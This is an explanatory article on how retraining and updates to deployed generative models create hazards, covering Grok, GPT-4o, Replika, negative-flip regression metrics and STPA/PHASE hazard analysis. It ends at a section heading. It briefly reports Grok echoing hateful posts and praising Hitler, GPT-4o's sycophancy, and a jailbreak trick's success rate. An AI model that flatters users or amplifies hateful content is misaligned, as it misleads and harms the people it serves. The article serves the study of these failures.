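# Hazards from retraining and updating deployed generative models, and how changes in evaluation feed back to developers

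## How deployed models are changed, tested and controlled

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, the AI company xAI changed code upstream of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and xAI took it offline after the change had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

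A generative model, such as the one behind Grok, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text or images to produce new text or images on request. Its developer keeps changing it for as long as it is in use, although people tend to speak of it as one product. OpenAI made five major updates to a single model, GPT-4o, in roughly its first year in the chatbot ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users often can judge such changes only by the model's answers. In spring 2026, customers of the developer Anthropic swapped prompts and benchmarks online to work out why its Claude models suddenly seemed worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

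Here, an update is any change to a deployed model, or to the system around it, that can alter the model's behaviour. The Grok case is one reason for this wide definition, because xAI had not changed the language model itself.

### What an update can change

Some updates change the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training sets and the model uses to calculate its output. Changing them by further training is called retraining. Developers usually start with a base model, which has already been trained at length on text or images, rather than from scratch. They then put it through post-training, which shapes how the model behaves towards users.

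OpenAI's post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning. The company collects a broad set of prompts with ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and trains the model to imitate them. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores each one, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. There are usually several of these scores, called reward signals. OpenAI's cover whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users.

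The weighting of each training signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In the simplest arrangement, the trainer multiplies each score by a weighting and adds the results. In an invented example, a blunt, accurate answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering, vaguer answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness has 80% of the weighting, the blunt answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. At equal weightings, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even though the correctness signal is as accurate as before. Because training repeats this comparison over many prompts, changing the weightings can alter how the model responds overall.

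A retrained version also rarely contains just one change. OpenAI's teams try out many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into a single candidate and evaluate it. A difference that a user notices may therefore be the joint effect of several adjustments, and the developer may not immediately know which of them is responsible.

Several developers also let business customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, such as a few thousand past exchanges with clients. This changes the model's weights or adds a small set of new ones, but only in that customer's copy. The customer's users therefore interact with a model that differs from the one the developer tested.

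The remaining kinds of update leave the model's weights unchanged. Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before whatever the user types, changes the model's input. This is quick and may take only one person. In February 2025 xAI's chief engineer blamed a single employee for a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that users spotted the line because xAI makes its prompts public, and that the company removed it. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact (2025) that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. Developers can also change settings to adjust the randomness of the output, cap its length, or change how much computation the model uses before it answers.

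Developers can also change the serving software, which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. This software assembles the prompt, fetches stored memories or search results, and runs the model on particular hardware. It often also passes both the request and the answer through safety filters, which are separate classifiers that block disallowed content. If an engineer changes a filter's threshold, the chatbot may suddenly start refusing acceptable requests or producing content that was previously blocked. The Grok change of July 2025 was also a change to this software, in which new code added old, discarded instructions to the prompt.

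### What a version goes through before and after release

Developers cannot tell from a model's weights how a new version will behave, so they have to test it. Testing practices differ between companies. The example used here is OpenAI's account from May 2025, which is unusually detailed.

The first tests are offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts and no real users. OpenAI's cover mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. These evaluations are easy to repeat, and they test two versions on the same prompts. OpenAI treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be. The proxy is imperfect because a fixed test can only measure what somebody thought to include.

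Experienced staff also talk to the new version. OpenAI informally calls this "vibe checks". The testers may notice a change in tone that no score measures, but it is hard to know how much their impressions should count against good scores.

Safety evaluations check the model against a minimum standard. Some are blocking, meaning a bad result stops the launch. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with an attack. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It had tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds checks for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately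 attack the model to find weaknesses. Outsiders can easily miss whether a test could have blocked the launch, because both kinds appear to them as "we tested for this".

If the candidate still looks good, a small number of users get it in an A/B test. The developer compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use with those of people who still have the old version. This is the first evidence from real conversations, but it consists of averages from a small sample. If an update made the model give dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, for example, a trial of 5,000 conversations would have about a 60% chance of containing no instance. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce about a thousand instances daily. Even if the trial included one, the average thumbs-up rating would barely move, particularly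 if the user liked the advice.

For this reason, developers often release an update gradually to a growing share of users and monitor it through usage data, complaints and automatic alarms. Monitoring covers many more users than a trial, but by the time it detects a problem, people have already been exposed to it. The last resort is to roll back to an earlier version. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, it first patched the system prompt because that was faster, and the full rollback then took around 24 hours. A rollback is itself an update, and it also removes any improvements in the new version.

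### Loss, hazard and the control loop

Safety engineers have thought about changing systems for much longer than AI developers have, and they have a vocabulary for describing them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of looking for hazards in how a system is controlled. Its examples are mostly aircraft and other machinery, but its terms are general.

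A loss is an outcome that stakeholders want to avoid because it harms something they value, such as an injury, a death, a leak of private information or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the escape of radioactive material and the loss is deaths in a nearby city. The engineers cannot control the wind or the city's location, but they can control whether the material escapes. For a chatbot, the hazard might be that the deployed version encourages people who describe a dangerous plan. The developer has some control over that encouragement, but no control over who uses the chatbot, which affects whether anyone is harmed.

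The handbook describes control as a loop, and its simplest example is a thermostat. The thermostat is the controller, and the air temperature of the room is the controlled process. Turning on the heat is a control action, which the controller takes to keep the process within bounds. The temperature reading is feedback. The controller uses this feedback, and perhaps other information such as the outdoor temperature, to maintain a process model, its internal picture of the state of the room. It can act only on that model. A thermostat mounted directly above a radiator will therefore register a warm room while the far corner stays cold, even if the sensor is accurate and the boiler works properly.

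*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts this scheme to AI as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). In its analysis of an image generator, the developers are the controllers, the model and its safety filters are the controlled processes, and evaluation metrics and user reactions are the feedback. By the same logic, choosing reward signals, releasing an update, editing the system prompt and rolling back are control actions. The process model is what the developers believe about their product, for instance that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

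Whether something is a controller or is being controlled depends on the loop. Rismani and colleagues also studied a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies. If a hospital requires its doctors to follow the warnings, the software in effect controls the doctors. Controllers can also be layered, as when a regulator controls a developer that controls a chatbot. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by changing the app for users everywhere.

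Developers build their own tests and can change them at any time, so a model's score can change even when the model has not. Say a team replaces an old safety test with an easier one and the score rises from 90% to 96%. The team now believes the model is safer and may release it, although it would have held the same model back a month earlier. A harder test can make an old fault look like a new one. Running the previous version of the model through the new test would show whether the model or the test caused the change, though this takes extra work. If there is no test for a trait, the team may be tempted to treat the lack of a result as a good result. Rismani and colleagues therefore include changes in how developers evaluate a model in the feedback loop, and the hazard analysis has to track them along with changes in the model.

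Leveson and Thomas distinguish feedback control from feedforward control, in which the controller acts before feedback shows the need. Their example is a driver who presses the accelerator when approaching a hill, before the car begins to slow. Releasing an update resembles feedforward control because the team has seen the candidate only in tests and must predict how it will behave with the public. That prediction can be wrong even if every test result was correct.

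### New hazards with no broken part

Older methods of safety analysis mostly look for components that fail. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas describe accidents in which no component failed. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on the local ferries travel with their engines off, so the rental cars could not drive off on arrival, and they held up the ferry system until enough tow trucks came. Another example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose descent engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. Deploying the legs produced a false touchdown signal, which was expected behaviour for those sensors. The software requirements did not account for the false signal, so the software shut down the engines as it was required to do after a landing.

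Updates to a chatbot can go wrong in the same way, and Replika is probably the clearest case. The company removed erotic role play, and the chatbot began to answer such messages with "let's change the subject". The update worked as intended, but many users had come to treat the chatbot as a partner. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared posts in the app's online community before and after the change and found mourning and worse mental health afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that people who post there are not a cross-section of the public, so the study doesn't show how common the distress was. A test of whether the new restriction worked would have found no problem, because the hazard came from combining a sudden refusal with an attachment that the earlier version had helped to build.

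Grok is a mixed case because the code that restored the old instructions was plainly at fault, but the harm also depended on the posts Grok was answering. xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the harm. These included instructions to reflect the tone of the post and to keep the reply engaging. Such instructions are close to harmless when the post is friendly, but in hateful threads they led Grok to join in. The language model was more or less following its instructions, and testing it without the added lines would have found nothing new.

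## 2019 to 2023: Updates that fix some answers and break others

Researchers began measuring the damage from updates before chatbots were widely used. They mostly worked with classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a few categories, such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay". A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, which makes it easy to see which answers an update has broken.

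### A more accurate model can make a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The new version makes fewer than half as many errors, but the doctor may act on them because she has stopped checking the predictions for elderly patients.

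The test of this idea was a game in which online workers decided whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). The only way to make money was to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares, and accept its advice everywhere else.

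Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update was compatible with what they had learned. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example, and it still got right every object it had gotten right before. For others, Marvin also began to fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved the team's results, but the incompatible one left workers worse off than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when it failed and were penalized for each mistake they made while doing so.

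The game is artificial. Marvin's failures followed a simple rule, and the researchers set the penalty for a mistake at four times the reward for a correct answer to imitate high-stakes work. The incompatible update would probably have done less harm with milder penalties. Still, the experiment isolates the mechanism well, since the only thing that went wrong was that people's beliefs about the model no longer matched it.

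Bansal and colleagues also proposed measuring that match with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A score of 100% means the update introduced no new errors. They then trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and again on 5,000. The extra data improved performance every time, but compatibility was often poor. For one type of classifier predicting hospital deaths, compatibility was only 40%, so the version trained on more data got wrong 60% of the cases the earlier version had got right.

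### Counting what an update breaks

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, counted the same damage differently. They called a test item a negative flip if the old version gets it right and the new version gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test items that are negative flips.

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives the same 1,000 prompts to two versions of a model. The old version answers 900 correctly and the new one answers 920.

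| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 860 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%. The negative flip rate is 40/1,000, or 4%, and compatibility is 860/900, or 95.6%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a net gain of 20 correct answers and miss that 100 results had changed. Half of the new version's 80 errors are on prompts the old version answered correctly, which users have the least reason to check.

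Published flip rates are not always comparable, because researchers use different denominators. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items the old version got right. In the example, that gives 40/900, or 4.4%, which is 100% minus the compatibility score.

Negative flips can occur even when the developer makes no mistake and the training data stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random values from which training started. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one with the other would break about 5.2% of the results and fix as many. This happens because training can end in many different sets of weights that are about equally accurate overall but fail on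 different images. Even replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced a negative flip rate of 3%.

People who ran such systems were familiar with regressions. *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 machine-learning practitioners, from data scientists to the heads of small companies, all of whom updated their models. Ten had built test sets to check for particular failures, and the other eight did no such testing but wanted to. The researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the counts are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

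The chief technology officer of a speech-training company reported that Google's speech-to-text service, which the company relied on, stopped detecting filler words such as "um" after an update. The company needed those words for its product, so it moved to Amazon. Many other customers may have preferred the cleaner transcripts, and a general test of transcription quality could easily have scored the change as an improvement.

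Another participant, a chatbot engineer, had the opposite problem. The team's test set had grown so large that requiring fewer than five failures made progress very hard. At the 4% flip rate in the invented example, a set of 1,000 tests that the old version passed would produce about 40 failures even with a good update. A rule against any regression would stop nearly every release, so developers have to decide which regressions matter. That requires a record of earlier results for each test, but Cabrera and colleagues found that practitioners ran their evaluations inconsistently and with different tools, and often lost the earlier results.

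### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Like the speech-training company, companies that built products on OpenAI's models could not see what an update had changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tried to find out in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, which was possible because OpenAI offered software developers dated copies of its models, called snapshots.

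GPT-4 appeared to get much worse on two of the tests. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that its accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, and they took the study as proof. OpenAI denied doing so.

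In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Princeton University researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found serious faults in both tests. All 500 numbers tested were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero, without either doing any mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They interpreted this as a reversed guess rather than a loss of skill.

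They objected that the programming test penalised formatting. The June version put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window. Chen and colleagues sent each answer unchanged to an automatic judge, which rejected the marks as invalid code. They did not check whether the code between the marks was correct.

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper. They added 500 composite numbers to the prime-number test and scored the programs again after removing the extra text. The results for GPT-4 changed a great deal:

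| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 prime and 500 composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs exactly as GPT-4 returned them | 52% | 10% |
| Programs without the extra text | 52% | 70% |

On programming, the apparent collapse became an improvement, from 26 correct answers out of 50 (52%) to 35 (70%). With so few problems, this is only weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at writing code, but it doesn't support the claim that it had become worse. However, the prompt had asked for code only, and the June version failed to follow that instruction, which the March version had followed.

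The prime-number result is harder to settle. The fall in accuracy shrank from 95 points to 33. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so its 51.1% accuracy is close to chance. The March version's 84.0% is much better than chance, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it was guessing too.

The explanation is probably in the choice of composite numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which have an obvious factor such as 2. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and removed any with a factor below 30, so that a model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites in that range would pass their filter. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score implies that it also recognised about 70% of Chen and colleagues'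 composites. It could apparently spot a number such as 16,450, but not one such as 4,757, which is 67 × 71. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that neither version tested whether a number was prime, but the June version had also stopped recognising composites with obvious factors, which was fairly useful.

The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt told it to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version wrote about four, enough for only "[No]", and the instruction made almost no difference to its accuracy.

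Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change, but they distinguish between capability and behaviour. In their account, a model gets its capabilities from its initial training, which the developer doesn't repeat, and fine-tuning affects which capabilities it shows for a given prompt. A change in behaviour is therefore not evidence that the model has lost an ability, because a different prompt might still bring it out. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed this sensitivity to prompts among the hard problems in evaluating language models.

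The distinction helps developers repair the fault but is little help to users. Software that depends on a particular kind of answer breaks either way, as Narayanan and Kapoor also accept. At the time, OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months, so companies could delay an update but not refuse it.

The rest of the study has had less attention but gives a better picture of what an update does. GPT-4 improved on some tasks. It directly answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions in June, down from 21% in March, and a well-known trick for getting around its restrictions worked 31% of the time, down from 78%. (Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.) It offered an opinion on 22.1% of survey questions, down from 97.6%, which could be better or worse depending on what the user wanted. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March score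 was low partly because the surrounding software could not read answers in the wrong format, even when they were factually correct.

On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Newly wrong answers must outnumber newly right ones by 4.2% of the questions, and the two together can't exceed 12.2%. The negative flip rate, the share of questions that went from right to wrong, was therefore between 4.2% and 8.2%, up to nearly twice the fall in accuracy.

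Some of these changes may have been chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues checked this for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey, where 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. To see how much answers varied without an update, they also ran each version twice. Between runs, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness can't explain most of the 27% change on that test.

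### How many prompts it takes to see a small fall

A fall in a test score from 70% to 67% is much easier to miss than one from 84% to 51%, although the smaller fall would still mean 300,000 more bad answers in every ten million. Because a score depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the test, a developer can blame the update for a lower score only if the fall is larger than chance would normally produce.

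Two conventional thresholds determine how large the test must be. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves the measured difference. On the normal distribution, the thresholds correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the true difference must be at least their sum, 2.80 standard errors.

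Suppose first that each version answers its own separate sample of prompts. For right-or-wrong answers with accuracy p, the variance is p × (1 − p). That gives 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210 for the old version and 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.221 for the new one, or 0.431 together. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.431/n, where n is the number of prompts per version. Solving for n gives:

n = 2.80² × 0.431 / 0.03² ≈ 3,800 prompts per version

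The developer can do much better by giving both versions the same prompts. If both are right or both are wrong, that prompt reveals nothing about which version is better, and some prompts are simply hard for every model. Only the prompts with different results count, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains in its derivation of the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. The variance is then roughly the share of prompts on which the results differ. If that share is 10%, with 6.5% broken and 3.5% fixed, the calculation becomes:

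n = 2.80² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 900 prompts

The reduction depends on how often the two versions differ. If they differ on 20% of the prompts, the test needs about 1,700 prompts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made both calculations for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. Using the same prompts reduced the required number by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39, with a median of 2.15, so the fourfold reduction in the example is larger than typical.

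Even with this saving, many tests are too small. Kotawala found that 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the size shown, by the usual thresholds, though the models in those pairs may still have differed in quality. Related questions make gaps even harder to detect, because a model that fails one question on a subject is more likely to fail the next. On another leaderboard, Kotawala found that four of nine gaps between neighbouring models were unresolved when every question was treated as independent, and six of nine after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject.

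A small test can falsely reassure developers. If a team runs 200 shared prompts on both versions and the results differ on 10% of them, it has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about six percentage points, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a three-point fall. When it missed the fall, it would find "no significant difference", which it could easily read as "no regression".

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that developers can use before a test to calculate how many questions it needs. The formula also shows how much they gain by asking each question several times, which reduces the noise from the model's randomness. Comparing versions of a model is only meaningful if the test stays the same. A larger test of average accuracy still won't reveal 40 broken prompts if the update also fixed 60 others. To find them, the team has to compare results prompt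 by prompt.

### Keeping what the old version got right

Ordinary training compares a model's answers with the correct ones and ignores the previous version's answers. To address this, Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right. A setting controls the size of this penalty, and raising it gives compatibility more weight relative to accuracy. In their three tests, a developer could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but raising the setting further made the new version noticeably less accurate.

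The method did not carry over well to large image classifiers. When Yan and colleagues tried essentially the same penalty, the negative flip rate fell only from 6.44% to 5.72% on one set of images and rose from 7.77% to 11.07% on another. They had more success training the new version to imitate the old one's outputs, especially on images the old one classified correctly. This cut the flip rate on the first set to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Bansal and colleagues had found imitation less effective, probably because their old models were trained on just 200 examples and were poor ones to copy.

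Language models made regressions harder to measure, because many of their answers are not simply right or wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) scored summaries by their similarity to a reference text and counted a regression whenever the new version's score was lower. For multiple-choice questions, it also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, since users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake. In the invented example above, the 40 prompts that both versions got wrong could contain many such changes, none of which would affect the negative flip rate.

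MUSCLE is meant for companies that adapt a general model to a particular task by training a small add-on called an adapter. When the general model changes, the company has to train a new adapter. MUSCLE trains it one word or word fragment at a time. Where the new adapter already predicts the correct word, training pulls it towards the new model's predictions. Where it doesn't, training pulls it towards the old model's. In the best case, an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced negative flips by 40%, so most of them remained. The method also needs examples with known answers, which an open-ended conversation rarely provides.

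Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips rather than prevent them. They studied updates to freely downloadable models of modest size, released over about two years. On a standard set of programming problems, every update within a model family failed at least 8% of the problems that the old version had solved. A signal that identified the risky prompts would let a developer send them to the old version or to a person. No signal was best for every task. The new version's own confidence was the most useful guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the two versions more often helped with harder mathematics and code. Sending prompts to the old version also requires keeping it running. The signals come from inside the models, so customers of a closed service could not calculate them.

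Researchers have since applied the same count to other parts of a system. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips, query by query, when a developer replaces the component that finds documents for a model to use. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether search results are relevant, including the effect of returning to an older version, which customers may do because the older version has become cheaper. In one comparison, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgments that Llama 3 had got right, while moving back lost 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 had got right.

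## 2023 to 2026: Hazard analysis that includes the developer team

Counting negative flips works when a team already has both versions of a model and a test with known answers. It can't reveal that a test is missing, or that one team ran the right test but never passed on the result. In hazard analysis, the analyst instead starts with the outcomes people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them, including decisions by the developer's own staff.

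### From failing parts to failing control

Engineers have had systematic methods for analyzing hazards since the 1940s. In one of the oldest, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), they list the parts of a machine or the steps of a process and ask how each could fail. As Rismani and colleagues recount, this approach became less effective as systems grew more complex and began to depend on software. In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different account of accidents, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a property of the whole system. In this model, safety depends on constraints that govern how the parts behave and interact, and an accident happens when the controls fail to enforce those constraints, whether or not any part has broken.

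Leveson and Thomas's handbook turns this model into the four steps of STPA. In the first step, analysts list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, and draw a system boundary around what they can control. In Rismani and colleagues' example, a company repairing a roof can fence off that roof to protect its workers but can't fence off the neighbour's roof. For a chatbot, a boundary around the AI model alone would leave out the staff who decide when to release it.

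The second step is to diagram the control loops. The controllers with the most authority go at the top. Arrows pointing down show control actions, and arrows pointing up show feedback. A down arrow with no matching up arrow means a controller is acting on a process without getting feedback about what happens to it.

In the third step, the analysts take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. The handbook gives them four possibilities to check. Suppose a developer limits a new version to 5% of users for a trial period:

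| Possibility | How limiting the release could be unsafe |
|---|---|
| The team doesn't do it | All users get a version with an undetected fault |
| The team does it | The new version repairs a dangerous fault, but 95% of users keep the old one |
| The team does it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The version has reached everybody before the team sets the limit |
| The team stops too soon or continues too long | The team lifts the limit after a day, before users have had time to report problems |

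In the second row, limiting a release prolongs the danger even though it sounds cautious, so the analysts record the context along with the action. A full entry, called an unsafe control action, lists the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard.

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would do such a thing. The team might lift the limit after a day because it believes the update is minor, which is a fault in its process model. Or complaints might go to a support department that doesn't forward them, which is a fault in the feedback. A better briefing would help in the first case but not in the second. Analysts then turn the scenarios into safety requirements, such as a rule that the release team must see the complaints before it lifts the limit.

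### The image generator and its two teams

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both FMEA and STPA on text-to-image models. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google Research, interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed such models, held workshop sessions with 15 artists from six countries, and read published documentation.

They assumed a typical system rather than analysing a particular product. In this system, one filter checks the user's prompt, the model generates images, and a second filter checks the images. Two teams control the system. A product team adjusts the image model, and a "responsible ML team" designs and sets requirements for the filters.

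The artists and developers described what they valued, and the researchers derived six losses from this: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They listed three hazards for the combined system of model and filters: it could produce an image that doesn't match the prompt, produce no image at all, or produce an unsafe one. A filter can therefore cause a hazard by blocking too much or too little.

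The researchers examined three stages and found about the same number of problems with each method:

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

Each list has 47 entries. With either method, the researchers noticed that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove newly coined English words. Many new words come from marginalised groups, so the model might not recognise words that artists from those groups use. Only the STPA list included failures between teams, such as the responsible ML team delivering its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

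The most relevant finding for updates is that, in the diagram Rismani and colleagues drew, the product team fine-tunes the image model but does not see the output filter's results. The team could therefore retrain the model, change what the filter has to catch, and never learn whether the filter still catches it. Testing only the model or only the filter would not reveal this problem.

The counts are not very informative. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and more time would presumably have produced longer lists. The researchers present the lists as illustrations rather than complete inventories.

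### PHASE and its three cases

In October 2024, Rismani and colleagues published the first version of PHASE, written for people who build AI but have no training in system safety. It draws on three case studies. The one on the image generator has the same interviews, artists and numbers of unsafe control actions as in 2023, so it is not separate evidence.

The other two are medical systems at the research stage. One is the warning system for sepsis in premature babies, which a Dutch hospital was running in shadow mode, meaning it made predictions that doctors did not use. The second is a Canadian project to let a reinforcement learning algorithm set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. The researchers chose the cases to cover different kinds of model and different degrees of human involvement. A doctor makes the final decision about sepsis, whereas the insulin algorithm acts without a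 doctor.

The first adaptation in PHASE is a broader set of losses. Engineers have mostly applied STPA to machinery, where people broadly agree on what counts as an accident. Rismani and colleagues add performance-related losses, such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, and sociotechnical ones, such as lost privacy or creativity. They advise analysts to choose four to six losses, and never more than ten.

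The choice of which losses to list matters because an analyst can only find routes to losses on the list. For example, an analyst who had listed only privacy and the exposure of minors to sexual content would have approved of Replika's removal of erotic role play, because users' distress was not on the list.

The researchers drew nine control diagrams across the three cases and sorted the unsafe control actions into three types. The first type is functional and occurs when the controller malfunctions, such as when the insulin pump can't release the required dose. The second comes from poor design decisions or misuse, such as setting a filter's threshold badly. The third comes from failures of communication or coordination, such as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to meet them before the launch.

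The researchers listed 17 unsafe control actions for the working insulin pump, which mostly amounted to giving too much or too little insulin. Many of the unsafe control actions for the image generator instead involved the two teams. Chatbots are probably more like the image generator, since several groups of staff separately adjust the model, the system prompt and the filters.

Some of the loss scenarios for the image generator describe updates, although the researchers do not call them that. In one, the hazard comes from leaving the filter unchanged. The responsible ML team fails to update the thresholds, so the product is released with old settings that may have suited a different use. The researchers attribute this to lack of time, unclear ownership of the settings, and staff who don't know how to change them.

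### When retraining entered the argument

The first version of PHASE mentions retraining in its introduction, as one reason the limits of an AI system are hard to assess. However, Rismani and colleagues illustrate change over time with the insulin algorithm, which adapts as it runs. A later revision, recent enough to mention ChatGPT 5.2, adds a class of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. The scenario with the old thresholds fits this class well.

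The idea that a change in evaluation belongs in the analysis was there from the start. The first version describes how three kinds of change would appear in a control diagram:

- A change in the model's outputs can appear as a changed control action. Where doctors must follow the sepsis warnings, a retrained version that raises more alarms gives them different orders.
- A change in the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers in which it encodes what it has learned, can appear in a process model. An insulin algorithm that has learned a new response to meals has a different picture of its patient.
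- A change in how people evaluate the model can appear in the feedback loop between the model and the developer team.

For a generative model, the feedback loop probably matters most. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not control what a model learns internally and sometimes do not understand it. Developers therefore depend on evaluation, and if the evaluation is out of date, so are their beliefs about the other two kinds of change.

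The account is short and doesn't say when to repeat the analysis. The PHASE guideline recommends updating the analysis as the product changes, especially if the control diagram changes. But retraining usually leaves the diagram's teams, filters and arrows the same. A team that waited for the diagram to change would fail to analyze the updates most likely to outpace its safeguards.

A better trigger would be the context recorded with each unsafe control action. Suppose the recorded context is that releasing the generator is safe only if the team has tested the filter on that version's images. Each retraining makes that condition false until someone repeats the test. Legislators have similarly had to decide which updates oblige a developer to reassess a system.

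### A filter that gets worse without changing

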